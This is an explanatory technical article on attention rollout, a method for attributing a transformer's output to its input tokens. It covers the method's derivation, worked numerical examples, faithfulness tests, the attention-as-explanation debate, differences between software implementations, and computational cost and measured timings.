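# Attention rollout as an explanation method for transformers: how it works, what it costs and how faithful it is

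## What is an explanation of a transformer's output meant to show?

Attention rollout estimates how much each part of a transformer's input contributed to its output. A transformer is a neural network, common in language processing and image recognition, that takes its input as a list of pieces and mixes information between them in each layer, in proportions called attention weights. *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (Abnar and Zuidema, 2020) proposed rollout to combine the weights of all layers into one score per piece of input. Users usually see these scores as a heat map over a sentence or picture, where the bright parts are supposed to mark what the output depended on. Whether such a map is right depends on what it is meant to show.

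Two classifiers serve as examples here. The Vision Transformer assigns a photograph to a class such as "dog". The other is a small sentence model that Abnar and Zuidema trained for their experiments. It takes a sentence cut off just before the verb and predicts whether the verb should be singular or plural. For "the key to the cabinets", the right answer is singular because the verb agrees with "key", and "cabinets" is a distractor. The model gets 96% of cases right.

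### The parts of a transformer

The input is made up of tokens. A token is a word or part of a word in the sentence model, and a square patch in the image model. In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) divide the image into a grid, so a 224 by 224 pixel image with 16 by 16 pixel patches yields 196 tokens. The network turns each token into a vector (768 numbers in the "Base" size) and adds a second vector that encodes the token's position.

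Both models also have a class token, written CLS, which doesn't represent any word or patch. The classifier's only input is the final layer's CLS vector, so information from the photograph or sentence must reach that vector to affect the output. This is why explanations built from attention usually start at CLS and work backwards through the layers.

The mixing happens in the attention layers. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced the transformer with this formula for it:

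$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

The layer multiplies each token's current vector by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. $Q$, $K$ and $V$ hold these for all tokens, one token per row, and $d_k$ is the number of entries in a key. To update one token, the layer takes the dot product of that token's query with every key, which gives one match score per token. It divides the scores by $\sqrt{d_k}$ to stop them from growing with the number of entries. The softmax then exponentiates each score and divides it by the sum of the exponentials, which gives positive attention weights that add up to 1. For example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The layer's result for the token is the sum of all the value vectors, each multiplied by its weight.

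The weights form a square matrix in which row $i$ lists the shares that token $i$ gives to every token, including itself. For the image model, this matrix has 197 rows and 197 columns (196 patches and CLS). Each layer runs the computation several times in parallel with different learned matrices. Each parallel copy is called a head, and a further matrix combines the heads' outputs. The Base model has 12 layers of 12 heads, so it produces 144 attention matrices, containing about 5.6 million weights, for a single photograph. Explaining an output by attention requires condensing these weights, and attention-based methods differ mainly in how they do it.

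The attention result does not replace the token's old vector. The layer adds the two, along a path known as the residual connection, so a token keeps its own content as well as what it takes from others. After that comes a feed-forward network, two linear maps with a nonlinear function between them, which works on each token separately and has a residual connection of its own. In the Vision Transformer, with $z$ for the token vectors and LN for a step that rescales each vector, one whole layer is

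$$z' = \text{MSA}(\text{LN}(z)) + z, \qquad z_{\text{next}} = \text{MLP}(\text{LN}(z')) + z'$$

where MSA is the attention step with all its heads and MLP the feed-forward network. Only MSA moves information from one token to another.

### Attribution, faithfulness and plausibility

An attribution is a score meant to measure how important one part of the input is to the output. A heat map displays these scores. *A Song of (Dis)agreement* (Neely, Schouten and colleagues, 2022) points out that attribution methods commonly assume the contributions are independent and can be added up. This is a simplification, because a transformer mixes information from different words so much that two words can matter together even when neither matters alone.

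An attribution is plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it matches what the model's output depends on. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) argues that treating the two as the same is dangerous. Its example is a separate text generator trained on human-written explanations to justify a model's decisions. The generator's justifications may read well even though nothing ties them to the decisions.

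It is easy to mistake a plausible explanation of an image classifier's output for a faithful one. Suppose a classifier outputs "cow" mainly because of the green pasture. A map that highlights the cow looks right but is unfaithful. Highlighting the grass would look like a mistake, but it would warn a user about photographs of cows on beaches. Faithfulness also doesn't depend on whether the output is correct, and Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, count a faithful account of a wrong answer as a good explanation.

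Researchers can check plausibility by asking people, but faithfulness is harder to check because nobody can observe a model's "reasoning" and compare the map with it. They use proxies instead. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes validating faithfulness as an open problem, since different proxies rest on different assumptions and their results can vary with the task and the model. The proxy that matters most for rollout is measured dependence, which involves removing or replacing part of the input, running the model again, and recording how much the output changes.

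### How to measure dependence

The simplest version changes one token at a time. Abnar and Zuidema's blank-out test replaces each word in turn with a placeholder for an unknown word and records the change in the probability of the correct class. Occlusion does the same to a picture by covering one region at a time. The fill value is whatever replaces the original content, such as a placeholder, black or a blur.

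This gives a second list of scores to hold against the attributions. Here is an invented case for the sentence model:

| Word | Change in probability when blanked out | Attribution |
|---|---|---|
| the (first) | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| key | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| to | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| the (second) | 0.02 | 0.15 |
| cabinets | 0.10 | 0.40 |

Spearman rank correlation compares the two orderings and ignores the sizes of the values. It is 1 if the orderings are identical, around 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other. Here it is 0.6, although the attributions put the distractor first. Kendall's tau, which several papers use instead, is the share of word pairs that the two lists put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Seven of the ten pairs agree, so tau is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

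Removing one token at a time misses redundancy. If either ear is enough for the model to predict "dog", covering one doesn't change the output, so both look unimportant. Other measures therefore remove several tokens together. Faithfulness correlation removes many random groups of tokens, one group at a time, and correlates the drop in the output with the sum of each group's attributions.

*RISE* (2018) proposed deletion and insertion scores for image classifiers, both of which follow the map's ranking of regions. To compute the deletion score, one removes regions from highest-scored to lowest, plots the model's confidence in the class against the fraction removed, and takes the area under the curve. If the regions scored highest are the ones the output depends on, confidence drops sharply early on and the area is small, so a lower score is better.

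Suppose a photograph of a dog is divided into only four regions, and two maps rank those regions in opposite orders. The numbers are again made up.

| Regions removed | Map A: head, body, grass, sky | Map B: sky, grass, body, head |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Each step covers a quarter of the image. To calculate the deletion score, we average the confidence at the two ends of each step, multiply each average by 0.25 and add the results. The score is 0.28 for map A and 0.66 for map B, so map A is more faithful by this test.

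Insertion starts from an empty image and restores regions in the same order, highest first, so a faster rise and a larger area under the curve are better. For map A, the confidence climbs from 0.05 through 0.50, 0.80 and 0.88 to 0.90, giving an area of 0.66. This curve is map B's deletion curve in reverse, as it must be when both tests use the same fill value. The two tests often use different fill values, and *Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers* (2023) defines the two scores with separate fill functions. It also notes that some studies stop after 3.6%, 30% or 50% of the pixels, so deletion scores from different papers may not be comparable.

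For text, Serrano and Smith use a test similar to deletion. They remove items from the top of a ranking until the predicted class changes, and count the items removed.

The pointing game counts how often the highest point of the map falls inside a box that a person drew around the object. It doesn't involve removing any of the input, and the map of the cow in the pasture would pass. *RISE* objects more generally that human-drawn regions cannot establish what caused a model's decision, so the pointing game is nearer to a test of plausibility than of faithfulness.

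### The dispute over attention as explanation

Before rollout, many papers used raw attention, the weights of a single layer, as attributions. This is a natural choice because the weights are positive, they add up to 1, and the model uses them. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested this practice on text models and found mostly evidence against it.

They argued that faithful attention weights should correlate with other measures of importance, and that different weights should produce a different output. To test the first claim, they compared attention with gradients (how strongly the output responds to a small change in each word) and with the effect of leaving each word out. For film reviews, the average Kendall's tau was 0.37 with gradients and about 0.30 with leaving words out. For sorting hockey posts from baseball posts, the correlation with gradients was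 close to 0.1. To test the second, they searched for weights that were as different as possible from the real ones but left the output nearly unchanged, and they often found them. In one negative review, moving the model's attention weight from "waste" to "was" gave the same prediction. Shuffling the weights of that review changed the output by a median of 0.006.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but criticized the search for alternative attention weights. Jain and Wallace had detached the weights from the network that computes them and picked new ones for each review separately. With an average of 179 tokens feeding into a single number, it would be surprising if no other combination of weights gave the same result. Wiegreffe and Pinter also wrote that attention provides *an* explanation, not *the* explanation, so finding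 another explanation does not make the first one false.

They then trained whole models to make the same predictions with different attention. This worked, but the weights changed less than in the review-by-review search. To test the substitute weights, they used them in a simple network that processes each word separately. On film reviews, that network reached an F1 score (a measure of classification accuracy) of 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights for all words and 0.700 with the substitutes. So the original weights carry information about which words matter, and using the substitutes is worse than weighting all words equally.

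That is a good answer to the claim that attention weights are arbitrary, but it defends their faithfulness less well, because the weights still correlate poorly with the effect of removing words. Wiegreffe and Pinter also say that the alternatives should make anyone looking for one true, faithful reading hesitate. Jain and Wallace conceded that gradients and word removal are no ground truth either. Serrano and Smith also found mixed evidence when they set attention weights to zero in trained models. Removing the item with the highest weight usually affected the output more than removing a random one, but in most cases it did not change the predicted class. In ten of their 16 models with an encoder (the part that processes words in context before attention), removing items in order of gradient rather than attention weight changed the class with fewer removals for over half the test texts.

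It is not obvious how much of this applies to transformers. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) points out that the debate mostly concerned BiLSTMs, networks that process a text word by word in both directions and have a single attention mechanism on top. A transformer has dozens of attention mechanisms, and no single one represents the attention of the whole model. But one of Jain and Wallace's side results is relevant to transformers. When they replaced the BiLSTM with an encoder that keeps every word separate, the correlation between attention weights and gradients on film reviews rose from 0.37 to about 0.65. They guessed that the correlation was lower with the BiLSTM because each of its states can contain information from every word of the text, while the heat map assigns that state's weight to just one word.

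### Why the last layer's weights are hard to read

Each attention layer in a transformer mixes vectors from different positions, so after the first layer the vector at the position of "cabinets" is already a blend of several words. Suppose most of that blend comes from "key", and CLS gives the position a weight of 0.8 in the last layer. A heat map of that layer would show "cabinets" as the reason for the answer "singular", even though the information CLS received from that position came mostly from "key". Neely and colleagues say they didn't use raw attention on a transformer because doing so would mean assuming that each vector stays tied to its original token.

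Abnar and Zuidema saw the effect in their sentence model. Attention patterns differed between positions in the first couple of layers, but the weights were close to uniform in higher layers. Over 2,000 test sentences, the Spearman correlation between the raw attention of CLS and the blank-out scores averaged 0.69 in the first layer, where each vector still represents one word. By the third layer it was −0.11. In the last layer, which produces the CLS vector the classifier uses, it was 0.29, with a standard deviation of 0.39 across sentences, so for many sentences that layer's ranking was no better than chance. They designed rollout to recover the link to the input words by multiplying the attention matrices of successive layers.

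## How does attention rollout compute its scores?

Rollout combines a model's attention matrices for one input into a single matrix that links the last layer directly to the input tokens. Row $i$ of this matrix estimates how much each input token contributed to the final vector at position $i$. For a classifier, the heat map uses only the CLS row.

For the Vision Transformer, the procedure is:

1. In each layer, average the 12 heads' attention matrices entry by entry. This leaves one matrix per layer, $A_1$ to $A_{12}$.
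2. Average each of these with the identity matrix $I$, which has 1 on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere: $M_l = 0.5A_l + 0.5I$.
3. Multiply the results from the first layer to the last, with each later layer on the left: $R = M_{12}M_{11}\cdots M_2M_1$.
4. Take the CLS row of $R$, which holds 197 scores.
5. Drop the score of CLS itself and arrange the other 196 in a 14 by 14 grid, in the order of the patches.

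The 197 scores are never negative and add up to 1. According to the documentation of PyHealth, a code library for models of health records, they add up to 1 because every row of every $M_l$ does, and multiplying such matrices preserves this. The 196 patch scores add up to less than 1 because part of the total goes to CLS itself.

Gosthipaty and Paul (2022), in the code tutorial *Investigating Vision Transformer representations*, add three steps for display. They divide the map by its largest value, enlarge it to the size of the photograph and multiply the photograph by the result. The highest-scoring patch therefore always appears at full brightness, even if its score is barely above the rest, so brightness is not comparable between photographs.

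Stopping the multiplication after layer 3 gives scores for the vectors at that depth, and Abnar and Zuidema plot these scores for every layer. They also read rows of the matrix other than the CLS row. For example, they hid a pronoun from BERT, a language model trained to fill in missing words, and read the row of the hidden position to see which person in the sentence that position drew on. Rollout does not use the model's predicted class, so the map is the same whichever class a user asks about.

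### Where the 0.5 comes from

The identity matrix stands for the residual connection. Let $V_l$ hold the token vectors entering layer $l$, one per row. Abnar and Zuidema write the layer's effect as

$$V_{l+1} = V_l + A_lV_l = (A_l + I)V_l$$

The rows of $A_l$ and of $I$ each add up to 1, so the rows of $A_l + I$ add up to 2. Dividing by 2 turns the entries back into shares:

$$M_l = \frac{A_l + I}{2} = 0.5A_l + 0.5I$$

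The 0.5 comes from rescaling the rows, not from measuring how much of its content a token keeps, and it is the same for every token, layer and model. The equation is also simpler than a real layer because it mixes the token vectors themselves, rather than the value vectors a transformer computes from them, and leaves out the feed-forward network.

Under this formula, a token always keeps at least half of its vector, and more if it also attends to itself. For example, a token with an attention weight of 0.2 on itself gets 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.6 on the diagonal of $M_l$.

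### Why multiply the matrices?

Abnar and Zuidema picture the model as a graph with one column of nodes for the input tokens and another for each layer. An edge connects each node to every node in the column below, and its weight is the corresponding entry of $M_l$. If that weight is the proportion of information that passes along the edge, then the proportion that passes along a whole path is the product of its edge weights. Many paths lead from CLS in the last layer to any given input token, so its score is the sum over all of them. For a model with $L$ layers and an input token $j$,

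$$R_{\text{CLS},j} = \sum_{k_1,\dots,k_{L-1}} M_L[\text{CLS},k_{L-1}]\; M_{L-1}[k_{L-1},k_{L-2}]\cdots M_1[k_1,j]$$

where each $k$ runs over all token positions. This is exactly the definition of a matrix product. In the Vision Transformer about $1.7\times10^{25}$ paths lead from the final CLS to each patch ($197^{11}$), and 11 matrix multiplications add them all up.

A model with two layers and three tokens (CLS, a and b) is small enough to check by hand. Suppose the first layer's matrix $M_1$ is

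| From | to CLS | to a | to b |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLS | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| a | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.05 |
| b | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.9 |

and the CLS row of $M_2$ is (0.6, 0.1, 0.3). Each input token has three paths, one through each position in the middle:

| Input token | Through CLS | Through a | Through b | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLS | 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 | 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005 | 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.015 | 0.38 |
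| a | 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 | 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 | 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.015 | 0.285 |
| b | 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 | 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005 | 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27 | 0.335 |

To compare this with raw attention, we undo the averaging with the identity matrix. The last layer's CLS row becomes 2 × (0.6, 0.1, 0.3) − (1, 0, 0) = (0.2, 0.2, 0.6), so raw attention gives b a score of 0.6 and a a score of 0.2. Rollout also ranks b first, but by a much smaller margin, 0.335 to 0.285. The difference comes mostly from the path through CLS. In the first layer, CLS attended much more to a than to b, and its vector carried that content into the second layer. The last layer's raw weights attribute this content to CLS, while rollout traces it back to a.

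Multiplying out the brackets shows what the residual connection contributes:

$$M_2M_1 = \tfrac{1}{4}\left(A_2A_1 + A_2 + A_1 + I\right)$$

Each term uses the attention of some layers and skips the others. The CLS rows of the four terms are (0.12, 0.34, 0.54), (0.2, 0.2, 0.6), (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) and (1, 0, 0), and their average is the rollout result. With 12 layers, rollout is the average of 4,096 such products, one for each possible choice of layers to use. Without the identity matrix, only the first term would remain, and the scores would be 0.34 for a and 0.54 for b.

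### Attention flow

Abnar and Zuidema proposed a second method, attention flow, that uses the same graph. It treats each weight as a capacity, the most flow an edge can carry, rather than as a proportion. For each input token, it then finds the maximum flow from CLS in the last layer to that token. The flow into each intermediate node must equal the flow out of it.

A path can carry only as much as its narrowest edge, so attention flow takes the minimum of the weights along a path where rollout takes their product. Paths that share an edge have to share its capacity, which is why the method needs a maximum-flow algorithm and runs much more slowly than rollout. With only two layers, no two paths to the same input token share an edge, so we can simply add them:

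- for a: min(0.6, 0.3) + min(0.1, 0.9) + min(0.3, 0.05) = 0.3 + 0.1 + 0.05 = 0.45
- for b: min(0.6, 0.1) + min(0.1, 0.05) + min(0.3, 0.9) = 0.1 + 0.05 + 0.3 = 0.45

Attention flow gives a and b the same score, although rollout scores b higher. CLS gets 0.7, so the scores add up to 1.6. The total can exceed 1 because attention flow calculates each token's score with the full capacity of the graph available.

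The tie is typical of attention flow. Abnar and Zuidema report that it tends to spread its scores over a set of important tokens without sharp distinctions, while rollout's scores are more concentrated. They considered attention flow more reliable in their tests. For example, with the pronoun hidden in "The author talked to Sara about ___ book", both methods agreed with BERT's preference between "his" and "her", but only attention flow did so in "Mary convinced John of ___ love". Two sentences are too few to decide between the methods, but they show that the choice between product and minimum can change the answer.

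### Are the scores Shapley values?

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021), in *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations*, tried to give attention flow a firmer theoretical basis. The Shapley value is a rule from game theory for dividing what a group of players earns together. The players are tokens, and a payoff function assigns a number to every group of them. A player's Shapley value is the average rise in the payoff when that player joins, taken over every possible order in which the players could join. Its properties include giving nothing to a player that never changes the payoff and equal shares to two players with the same effect. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky regard such properties as axioms of faithful interpretation.

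Their result concerns tokens in the same layer. They compute one maximum flow through the whole graph, take the total flow as the payoff, and argue that the flow leaving each token is its Shapley value. The proof relies on the claim that blocking one token doesn't affect the flow through the others, since tokens in the same layer have no edges between them.

Metzger, Siber and colleagues (*Attention Flows for General Transformers*, 2022) reject that claim because tokens without a direct connection can still share limited capacity elsewhere in the graph. In the three-token example, CLS alone can carry a flow of 0.7, and a and b can each carry 0.45 alone, but all three together can carry only 1. The flow a token adds therefore depends on which tokens are already included. Averaging each token's added flow over all six orders in which the tokens can be included gives Shapley values of 0.45 for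 CLS, 0.225 for a and 0.325 for b.

Computing a single maximum flow may not give these numbers, because many different flows through a graph can reach the maximum total. Azarkhalili and Libbrecht (2025) point this out in *Generalized Attention Flow* and found that it is common in practice. In the example, a can receive anything from 0 to 0.45 while the total stays at its maximum of 1. To fix this, the paper adds a penalty that rises steeply as the flow on an edge approaches zero or full capacity. Only one flow then minimizes the combined objective, so the scores are well defined.

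Metzger and colleagues instead compute a separate maximum flow for each token, as in the original method, and define a group's payoff as the sum of its members' flows. Each token then adds its own flow no matter which tokens joined before it, so that flow is its Shapley value. Metzger and colleagues call this correspondence trivial. Azarkhalili and Libbrecht also define the payoff as a sum of the members' own flows in their proof, so their penalty makes the solution unique but doesn't deepen the link to game theory.

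Ethayarajh and Jurafsky say that none of this can extend to rollout. They first make their argument for raw attention and describe its extension to rollout as trivial. They argue that the payoff would have to be the total attention. Every token that attends to others gives out weights that add up to 1, so each would raise the payoff by the same amount and deserve the same share. Equal shares contradict the scores whenever one token receives more attention than another.

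But the argument depends on a payoff in which the attention to an absent token goes to the remaining ones. If a group's payoff is instead the sum of its members' scores, then any list of scores consists of Shapley values, including rollout's. Being Shapley values is therefore little evidence that scores are faithful. It would be stronger evidence only if the payoff were the model's output when only the group's tokens are present, and none of these proofs uses that payoff.

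### The simplifying assumptions

Abnar and Zuidema ask for caution in interpreting the scores. Their main assumption in rollout is that input tokens combine linearly from layer to layer, in proportions set by the attention weights. They offer both methods as tools for visualization and debugging, and write that it is wrong to equate attention with explanation.

They also use the assumptions to explain why rollout was not more accurate than attention flow. Rollout passes information on in exact proportion to the attention weights, which is stricter than attention flow's method of finding the most that could get through. This strictness would help if the weights were the true proportions, but they are only approximations, so attention flow's looser calculation seemed to be an advantage.

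Abnar and Zuidema average the heads for simplicity. Following one head through all the layers would be worse because it would assume that heads never exchange information, but each layer combines their results before the next layer begins. To study a single head, they multiply its matrix by the rollout of the layers below, with all the heads in those layers merged.

Their experiments used only encoders, in which every token can attend to every other. They warn that in a decoder, where a token cannot attend to later ones, both methods would favor the first tokens unless the user corrects for this beforehand. For future work, they suggest building the graph from better estimates of the weights or adjusting the weights with gradients.

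### What implementations change

Software packages use the name "attention rollout" for several different calculations. PyHealth and the tutorial by Gosthipaty and Paul follow the original method, as does the explanation library InterpretDL by default. A demonstration app on Hugging Face and *AttentionRollout* in PnPXAI, another explanation library, have defaults that differ from it.

| Implementation | How it merges heads | Small weights | Position of later layers |
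|---|---|---|---|
| PyHealth | mean | keeps them | left |
| Gosthipaty and Paul | mean | keeps them | left |
| InterpretDL | mean | keeps them | left |
| Hugging Face app | mean by default; maximum or minimum optional | discards the lowest 90% by default | left |
| PnPXAI | minimum by default; maximum or mean optional | discards the lowest 90% by default | right |

**Merging heads.** The maximum keeps a connection if any one head makes it, and the minimum keeps only what all heads share. Suppose the CLS row is (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) in one head and (0.1, 0.2, 0.7) in another. After adding the identity matrix and rescaling the row to add up to 1, we get:

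| Rule | CLS | a | b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Maximum | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| Minimum | 0.79 | 0.14 | 0.07 |

The rule for merging heads changes both the ratio between a and b and how much weight stays on CLS. With the minimum, the merged rows add up to less than 1, so the identity matrix makes up a larger share of the total. With the maximum, they add up to more than 1, so the identity matrix's share is smaller. Attention and the residual connection are therefore weighted equally only with the mean.

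**Discarding small weights** makes the map less diffuse. If we set every attention weight below 0.3 to zero in the three-token example and rescale the rows, the scores become 0.39 for CLS, 0.23 for a and 0.38 for b. b's lead over a grows from 18% to 60%. Both packages choose the lowest weights to discard from the whole matrix rather than from each row. A patch that spreads its attention evenly over the image can therefore lose all of its weights, and the calculation then treats it as if it had received nothing from other patches in that layer.

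In the Hugging Face app, discarding weights also exposes an error in the rescaling. The code divides each column by the sum of the corresponding row, when it should divide each row by its own sum. This is harmless when every row sums to 1, as happens when the heads are averaged and no weights are discarded. With the default setting, the error can up to double the entries in a token's column in each layer, and the increase is largest for tokens whose own weights were mostly discarded.

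**Order of multiplication.** The later layer's matrix has to be on the left for the CLS row to trace the final CLS vector back to the input. PnPXAI puts each new matrix on the right, so if it receives the layers from first to last, as a forward pass would normally supply them, it computes $M_1M_2$ instead of $M_2M_1$. This can change which token scores higher. If the a and b rows of $M_2$ in the example are the same as those of $M_1$, the reversed product gives 0.335 for a and 0.285 for b, which are the correct scores with the two tokens swapped.

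InterpretDL lets the user start the multiplication at a later layer. The columns then correspond to vectors that earlier layers have already mixed, although the heat map still displays them as patches. In the example, starting at layer 2 gives scores of 0.1 for a and 0.3 for b, which restores the three-to-one ratio of raw attention.

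## How fast is rollout, and what does it need from the model?

Rollout requires one forward pass, a run of the model from input to output, and some matrix arithmetic. It doesn't require a backward pass, the run in the opposite direction that computes gradients. The computation and effort involved therefore depend on how much the arithmetic adds to the forward pass and how easily a user can extract the attention matrices from the model.

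### Counting the operations

Abnar and Zuidema's formula for rollout multiplies $n$ by $n$ matrices, where $n$ is the number of tokens. Each product has $n^2$ entries, and each entry takes $n$ multiplications, so the usual method takes $n^3$ multiplications per layer. Their paper gives a lower figure of $O(dn^2)$ for a model with $d$ layers, which would mean that the work grows at most in proportion to $d$ and $n^2$.

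The lower figure is right for a heat map, which needs only the CLS row of $R$. To compute that row without the others, one starts with the CLS row of $M_{12}$, multiplies it by $M_{11}$, multiplies the resulting row by $M_{10}$, and continues down to $M_1$. A row times a matrix takes only $n^2$ multiplications. For ViT-B/16, the Base-size Vision Transformer with 197 tokens and 12 layers, the totals are:

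- one row: $11 \times 197^2 \approx 0.43$ million multiplications
- the whole matrix: $11 \times 197^3 \approx 84$ million multiplications

Averaging the heads beforehand requires adding up all 5.6 million attention weights, which takes more computation than carrying one row through the layers. Ayyar, Benois-Pineau and Zemmari (2025), in *There is More to Attention*, include this step in the complexity they give, $O(LHN^2)$ for $L$ layers, $H$ heads per layer and $N$ tokens.

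Even rollout's full matrix product adds less than 1.5% to the arithmetic of the forward pass. The four learned matrices in each attention step (for queries, keys, values and merging the heads) alone require 5.6 billion multiplications over all tokens and layers, and the feed-forward network adds more.

Computing one row instead of the whole matrix saves more work as inputs get longer. At 2,000 tokens, rollout on a model of the same size takes 44 million multiplications for one row and 88 billion for the whole matrix, which is more than the 57 billion for the four learned matrices. PyHealth computes the whole matrix and then takes the CLS row.

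For attention flow, Abnar and Zuidema give $O(d^2n^4)$, the square of their figure for rollout. This can be derived from the size of the graph, which has about $dn$ nodes and $dn^2$ edges. A good maximum-flow algorithm takes steps proportional to nodes times edges, or $d^2n^3$, and must run once for each of the $n$ input tokens. For ViT-B/16 the formula gives 217 billion steps. This is an upper limit, and an actual run may take fewer, but it explains why rollout is more practical for images.

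### Measured times

On a GPU, rollout adds more time than these counts suggest. *Learning to Estimate Shapley Values with Vision Transformers* (2022) includes timings for a classifier that labels bone X-rays as normal or abnormal. Rollout took 10.0 milliseconds per image, compared with 6.4 for reading the last layer's attention, which takes little more than a forward pass. This is probably because, when operations are small, a GPU spends much of its time starting them and moving data rather than multiplying. The difference can disappear in a longer job. *[Re] Improving Interpretation Faithfulness for Vision Transformers* (2025) lists the same total running time for raw attention and rollout in an image segmentation experiment.

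Most other methods need more passes through the model than rollout does. Saliency, the simplest gradient method, takes one forward and one backward pass, as does Grad-CAM, which uses gradients to weight the model's internal features. SmoothGrad repeats both passes for several noisy copies of the image and averages the gradients. Integrated gradients does the same for images along a path from a blank image to the real one. AttnLRP passes the output's score back through the layers using rules designed for transformers. RISE and occlusion don't use gradients, but they run the model again for every masked version of the image.

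The largest set of timings comes from *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 13 methods on eight image models. The table compares these timings with the two other sets, in milliseconds per image.

| Method | Ayyar and colleagues | *Learning to Estimate Shapley Values with Vision Transformers* | Nishankar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout | 11 | 10.0 | 41.0 |
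| Saliency | – | 23.0 | 31.9 |
| Grad-CAM | 32 | 26.2 | 26.5 |
| SmoothGrad | – | 121.2 | 20.9 |
| AttnLRP | 90 | – | 57.4 |
| Integrated gradients | – | 123.3 | 479.6 |
| RISE | – | 8,171 | 669.9 |
| Occlusion | – | 816 | 11,011 |

The last column is an unreliable ranking of the methods' speed because Nishankar and colleagues timed rollout and AttnLRP only on ViT-B/16 but averaged the other methods over all eight models, some of which are much smaller. In that column, rollout is slower than Grad-CAM and takes about twice as long as SmoothGrad. SmoothGrad is also faster than saliency, although it computes the same kind of gradient several times. Differences of 10 or 20 milliseconds are therefore little evidence that one method is faster than another. Only rollout and AttnLRP were timed on the same model, and rollout is the faster of the two. The code reads the attention weights through custom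 hooks, functions that run whenever the model reaches a given layer, and these may account for part of rollout's 41 milliseconds.

The middle column, by contrast, is biased in favor of rollout. Rollout ran on batches of 16 images, while saliency, Grad-CAM, RISE and occlusion ran on one image at a time, which uses a GPU less efficiently.

Ayyar and colleagues provide the best comparison because they timed every method on ViT-B/16 with the same GPU. Grad-CAM took about three times as long as rollout. Two versions of their own method allow an even closer comparison. The first, a variant of rollout that keeps the heads separate and filters out all but unusually high scores, took 12 milliseconds. The second also weights the attention by its gradients, and it took 30. Most of the extra time is spent on the backward pass, which they estimate requires roughly twice as much computation as a forward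 pass.

Rollout is probably two to three times as fast as a typical gradient method on the same model, though a well-designed gradient method may be nearly as fast. Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026) did not time rollout in *Learn to Rank*, but on ViT-B/16 they measured 6 milliseconds for LeGrad, which uses the gradients of the attention weights, and 14 milliseconds for Grad-CAM. Both methods use a backward pass, so the implementation can affect speed about as much as the backward pass does.

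Rollout's speed advantage over perturbation methods, which mask parts of the input, is much larger and doesn't depend on such details. RISE took 16 times as long as rollout in one set of timings and about 800 times as long in the other. Much of that time is due to the number of masks, and the slower RISE run used 2,000 per image. Few users would notice the difference between 11 and 32 milliseconds on a single photograph, but at those speeds a million photographs would take about 3 hours with rollout and 9 with Grad-CAM. Occlusion, at 11 seconds per image, would take 127 days.

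Rollout's speed advantage over gradient methods also grows with the number of classes to explain, because gradient methods need a separate backward pass for each class. For a classifier of 37 pet breeds, *Learning to Estimate Shapley Values with Vision Transformers* reports 811 milliseconds for saliency maps of all the breeds and 11 milliseconds for rollout. However, rollout produces a single map for all 37 breeds, so it saves time only for users who don't need to tell the classes apart.

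### Getting the attention matrices

Rollout needs the attention weights of every head in every layer. For one photograph in ViT-B/16, they take up about 22 megabytes at four bytes per weight, which a modern GPU can easily hold. But the memory grows with the square of the number of tokens. *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) describes a typical case for a model that reasons about images in text, with 28 layers of 28 heads and 2,000 tokens of reasoning. Storing just the attention weights among those tokens would take 6.3 gigabytes, for 3.1 billion weights at two bytes each.

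Averaging the heads as soon as each layer has run reduces this by a factor of 28. A program that computes the whole matrix product can reduce it further by multiplying each layer's matrix into the running product during the forward pass, then discarding that layer's matrix. The one-row shortcut needs less arithmetic, but it works backward from the last layer, so it must keep every layer's averaged matrix until the forward pass ends.

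A more serious obstacle is that much current software never produces the matrices. Ordinary attention code writes the full $n$ by $n$ matrix to the GPU's main memory and reads it back for each further step. FlashAttention is a fused kernel, a GPU program that combines these steps into one. It processes the matrix in small tiles in the chip's fast memory and never writes the whole matrix to main memory, so its memory use grows with $n$ rather than $n^2$. *GatedFWA* (2025) describes FlashAttention as the default in current software for language models.

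Users can still compute gradients with respect to the input when a model uses fused kernels. *Fast and Exact Relative-Position Attention via Structure-Aware Kernels* (2026) explains that FlashAttention recomputes the attention weights on the chip during the backward pass instead of storing them. Saliency and integrated gradients therefore work even when the kernel doesn't return the attention matrices that rollout multiplies. Methods that weight the attention by its gradients also need these matrices.

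The simplest solution is to turn off the fused kernel, which adds little overhead at 197 tokens. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026), which uses attention maps to make robots safer, rejects this as too slow for real-time control. Its method leaves the kernel on, saves the vectors that enter each attention step, and afterwards recomputes the attention weights for one head in one layer. Rollout would have to recompute them for every head in every layer.

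One-row rollout could in principle avoid storing the attention matrices. *Learning how to Forget* (2026) modifies FlashAttention to return the total attention each token receives, which is a row of ones multiplied by the attention matrix. Replacing the ones with rollout's current row would give the product rollout needs from each head, still computed tile by tile. The program would have to keep every layer's queries and keys, but their size grows only linearly with $n$.

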